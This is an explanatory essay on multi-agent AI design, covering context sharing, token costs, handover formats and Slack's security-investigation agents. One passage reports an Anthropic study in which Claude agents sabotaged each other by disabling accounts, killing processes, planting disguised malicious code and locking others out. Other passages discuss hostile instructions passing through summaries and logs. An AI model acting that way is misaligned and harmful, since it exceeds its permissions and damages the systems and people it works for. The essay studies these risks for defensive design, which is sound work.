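Suppose the verifier now compares the bank's totals with the ledger for the past four days. The agent was right about the 60-second limit and its repair works, so tonight's payments have all arrived, but the payments from the three failed nights are still missing. The verifier cannot post them, so it reports the failed condition to a person. It can find this gap only if the company's conditions require every day's payments to reach the ledger, because the repair would pass a condition that required only a working job.

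## What separation costs and how much to pass across

Every barrier between contexts, including the one around the verifier, can also keep out information an agent needs. Some developers therefore argue that agents working on the same job should share everything they have read and done.

### The case for full sharing

Yan (2025) makes this argument in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, drawing on his work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In his example, a coordinator building a copy of the game Flappy Bird asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird the player can move up and down. The first misunderstands its task and draws a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves quite differently from the one in the game. A final agent then has to combine two pieces that don't fit together.

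Yan argues that giving both subagents the original request would not be enough, because a real request usually emerges from a long conversation and several tool calls, and any detail could change what the subtask means. His first principle is therefore to pass on the full record of an agent's work instead of single messages. Even that fails when two subagents work at the same time, since neither sees what the other is doing and they may choose different visual styles. His second principle is that actions involve unstated decisions, which cause trouble when they conflict. He advises developers to reject by default any design that breaks either principle, and to start with one agent in one continuous context.

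A similar loss could occur in the accounts job. Suppose the investigating agent sets a limit of 300 seconds because another job needs the bank connection six minutes later, but passes on only the number. When the files grow again, a second agent might raise the limit to 600. That value passes the company's range check, but the two jobs then need the connection at the same time. Paglieri and colleagues defended open channels as a way to expose cheating, but Yan's objection would apply even if every agent were honest and every source reliable.

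Ten months later, in *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), he still rejected groups of agents that all make changes, but he described designs that work at Cognition. In these, one agent makes the changes and others advise it. How much context they share depends on the adviser's job:

- A reviewer starts with none of the coding agent's context. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of these are severe. The coding agent then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which reports to act on.
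- A stronger model, which a weaker one consults on hard problems, receives a copy of the weaker model's whole context, because a selection might leave out something important.

Cognition also lets a manager agent divide a large task among other agents. This took extra work, partly because a manager agent tends to assume that the agents it directs already know what it knows.

Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the coding agent's context, and Song's experiment found only a small, uncertain advantage for a fresh session over a single review in the old session. Still, Yan now accepts much of the separation pattern, including read-only research agents and reviewers with a fresh context. The main remaining disagreement is about how much the agent that makes the changes should see.

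### Agents that did not know about each other

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what can happen when several agents change the same system without knowing each other's instructions. In each run, researchers gave three copies of one Claude model the same Python backend (the server side of an application) and asked each copy to convert it to a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

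All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and turned to sabotage. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed on a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, for instance when one agent locked the others out, or never settled. Some Mythos runs also had a lockout before the truce, so agents could do harm even in runs that ended peacefully.

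These agents lacked working context. A line stating that two other agents had different orders would have explained why the server kept changing, which no reading about programming languages could have done. In many of the truces, agents explained the conflict in files or in notes attached to their code, and asked a person to intervene. Sharing all the context could not have resolved the conflict by itself, because the three orders were incompatible. Anthropic reports no runs in which the agents knew about each other from the start, so it is unclear how much of the sabotage came from ignorance. A company could prevent much of this by recording which agent has orders for which system and letting only one at a time make changes.

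Anthropic also tested how well groups of agents make decisions when their members hold different facts. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four held favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent held pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An investigation that gives each agent a different source runs the same risk. One precaution is to have every agent list its findings before the discussion.

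### One agent compared with a split

*Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026) compared three designs on tasks that require tools. Each configuration ran 15 tasks on GPT-4o, with 6 to 25 distractors (irrelevant extras in the context).

| Design | Time with 6 distractors | Time with 25 distractors | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71 s | 231 s | 3.24× |
| Separate planner and executor, shared memory | 108 s | 244 s | 2.26× |
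| Separate planner, executor and memory | 189 s | 260 s | 1.38× |

All three designs completed every task. With few distractors, the single agent scored higher than the full split on all five quality measures. The largest gap was in parameter accuracy (8.08 against 7.12 out of 10). Three of the other four gaps were below 0.3, which could easily be due to chance with 15 tasks. The partial split did not score highest on any measure, and Sompalle advises against separating roles while leaving the memory shared.

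Sompalle concludes that the full split works better under heavy noise. Its running time grew much less than the single agent's, but the single agent was still 29 seconds faster at the highest load. Sompalle scored quality only in the low-noise case, so it's unclear whether clutter lowers the single agent's quality. The tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may behave differently.

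The single agent also did better in a much larger comparison from October 2026. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop or a telecom company, each with a written policy. In the divided version, one agent planned and spoke to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on policy. The divided version did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. It also cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much and did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database.

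Runs that used up their token budget accounted for 74% of the loss. The budget was generous, at four times the 75th percentile of single-agent token use. When it was removed in three of the combinations, the divided version at best matched the single agent, and in one of them it needed 5.5 times as many tokens to do so.

The planner in this study never saw the descriptions of the database tools, which only the database agent had. As a result, the database agent carried out just 25% of the planner's write orders exactly as issued. Another 13% named tools that did not exist, and 19% used the wrong names for arguments. When Yang and Shi showed the planner the tool definitions in a small trial, 13 of 18 orders went through unchanged, but they did not repeat the main experiment. The study is therefore weak evidence against designs such as CaMeL, whose planner knows its tools, and better evidence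 that withholding working context from a planner harms performance.

There is also a theoretical argument for the single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the fact that a message between agents can draw only on what the sender had. If Y is the right answer, C the full context and M a message produced from C, then

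I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. An ideal reader therefore does at least as well with the full context as with any summary of it. Real models are not ideal readers, so Tran and Kiela tested how damage to the context changes the result. They gave a single agent and a chain of agents the same budget of 1,000 tokens for reasoning, and asked questions that require combining several facts.

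The single agent did better when random tokens replaced 30% of the context, but the chain did better at 70%. When irrelevant sentences were added instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Clutter alone therefore seems a weaker reason to split than corrupted material. But random tokens are a poor stand-in for a plausible false claim or a hostile instruction, and these results come from only one model, Qwen3-30B.

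Studies that favour several agents often give them more computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which several agents beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine the answers.

Sompalle, Yang and Shi, and Tran and Kiela all tested without an attacker. Their results help estimate the drawbacks of separation, but they don't measure the protection it provides.

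### The cost in tokens

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, which is almost 4 times as many as a single agent. On Anthropic's own research tasks, a lead Claude Opus 4 agent with Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Much of that gain may come from the extra tokens, since token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results on a web-browsing benchmark. Anthropic considers multi-agent systems a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context.

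*Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports a newer estimate from Anthropic that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go to duplicated context, coordination messages and handover summaries.

Some of this is avoidable. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) reports that five-agent code-review systems used 42,000 to 71,000 tokens a run, and that 29% to 38% of those tokens were context the receiving agents did not act on. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a planner and an executor only the context for the current subtask. Their system outperformed the methods they compared it with and used up to 82% fewer tokens. Separation therefore wastes tokens when every agent receives a copy of everything, but it can save them when narrow contexts replace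 one that keeps growing.

A longer handover also gives the model more tokens to process. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of m tokens as about 2m, because one agent writes it and another reads it. In the accounts job, a 400-token report would count as about 800. A 60,000-token transcript needs no extra writing, but the runtime sends the transcript or report to the model again with every call. If the repair takes ten calls, the model processes 600,000 tokens of transcript, compared with 4,000 for the report. Providers often charge less for repeated text, which reduces the difference in price.

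### Four forms of handover

A designer can choose how much of the research reaches the agent that acts:

| What the agent that acts receives | What it loses | What contamination can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Nothing, if the transcript fits in the window | Hostile text, false claims, abandoned theories and examples of rule-breaking |
| Free summary | Whatever the summariser omits, which may include doubts and sources | False claims stated as fact, and instructions in the summariser's own words |
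| Structured findings with evidence | Anything the form has no field for | Wrong values and misread evidence, plus hostile text if the agent opens the evidence |
| Bare verdict | The reasons, the alternatives and any means of checking | A wrong answer |

A full transcript suits an adviser that cannot change anything, such as the stronger model in Yan's design. Passing one to a receiver that can edit live systems removes the separation.

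A free-form summary uses fewer resources but is not much safer. Even a short one has room for an instruction, as the capacity calculation for planners showed, and a filter may miss one that the summary passes on, as in Wang, Goyal and colleagues' experiment. The summary can also lose the information that Yan wants to preserve. He recommends a summarising model only for very long tasks and says it is hard to get right. Cognition has trained a smaller model for this purpose.

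Structured findings separate a claim from the evidence for it. A finding in the accounts job could contain the setting's name, the proposed value and a test run number. Code can then look up the test and check the result without showing the log to the agent that edits the configuration. The evidence helps only if it is checked, because a false finding can cite a real test that shows something else. The form also needs a way to report unexpected causes, such as an expired certificate. An "other cause" box would send these cases to a person without passing free text to the acting agent.

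A bare verdict is usually enough for a decision that is already well defined, such as whether to accept a repair, but it helps little in choosing what to do next. In the accounts job, the company could not have learned from "fail" alone that payments were missing.

Passing material to the investigating agent is less dangerous than passing it back. The label rules allow it, so the investigating agent can read the whole order, the permissions and the reasons behind them. This answers part of Yan's objection, because a subagent that knows what the whole job is for is less likely to misread its own part. But an agent that reads hostile pages and can send web requests might leak what it knows, so it should not receive passwords or customer data that it doesn't need.

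### Slack's security investigations

Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a system that uses structured handovers to investigate security alerts, which can take hundreds of model calls. A Director agent decides what to ask, several Experts search different data sources, and a Critic checks their findings. The system passes no message history from one agent's run to the next. Instead, the agents work from three documents:

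- **The journal** contains the Director's short notes. Each one has a type, which is decision, observation, finding, question, action or hypothesis, and may cite evidence. Every agent reads the journal.
- **The review** gives each finding a score from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence supports it. The Critic starts from a summary of the findings and can open the tool call and the result behind any of them.
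- **The timeline** combines the latest review, the journal and the previous timeline into one sequence of events. The Critic leaves out events without credible evidence and lists up to three important gaps.

Of 170,000 findings, the Critic rated 37.7% as trustworthy, meaning that several sources supported them and none contradicted them. It gave 25.8% a score below 0.5, including 15.4% that had no evidence or misinterpreted it. If the Experts had passed on free-form summaries without scores, the Director might have been unable to tell these findings from the sound ones. The Critic is also a language model, although a stronger one than the Experts use. Slack doesn't report how its scores compare with human ratings, so the true share of bad findings could be higher or lower.

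One of Slack's examples shows how the journal can spread a premature conclusion. An alert reported that someone had loaded a kernel module, which is code that runs inside the operating system. At 09:35:15 the Director noted a preliminary assessment that this was a false alarm. Within a minute it had prepared a question for one of the Experts, and at 09:40:47 it recorded that all four Experts agreed. They were right, as a developer had only been installing a package. But any Expert that started work after the first note had already read the Director's assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions.

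Slack's engineers warn that sharing too much encourages confirmation bias. Because journal entries have types, ordinary code could guard against this by sending the Experts the questions and confirmed findings but holding back hypotheses and assessments until the Experts have reported.

A different risk is that the timeline could omit a true finding because it contradicts a shared mistake. The Critic removes findings that do not fit the wider account, on the theory that an invented event rarely fits as well as a real one. If several agents in the accounts job had believed that the bank had changed its file format, the Critic might have removed the measurement pointing to the 60-second limit. The Critic also reads raw tool results, so text that an outsider planted in a log could influence the scores that the Director relies on. Slack reports no tests of either problem.

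In Slack's example, the investigation ended with advice to adjust the alert rule. A system that also acts on its conclusions needs to pass less information to the agent that carries out the last step. In the accounts job, the investigating agents could keep a journal like Slack's, while the agent that edits the configuration receives a single form. Besides the setting, the value and the test number, the form could include the highest safe value, so that a later agent knows to leave the connection free for the other job. If the editing agent needs more information, it could send back questions from a fixed list, up to a limit set by the company.
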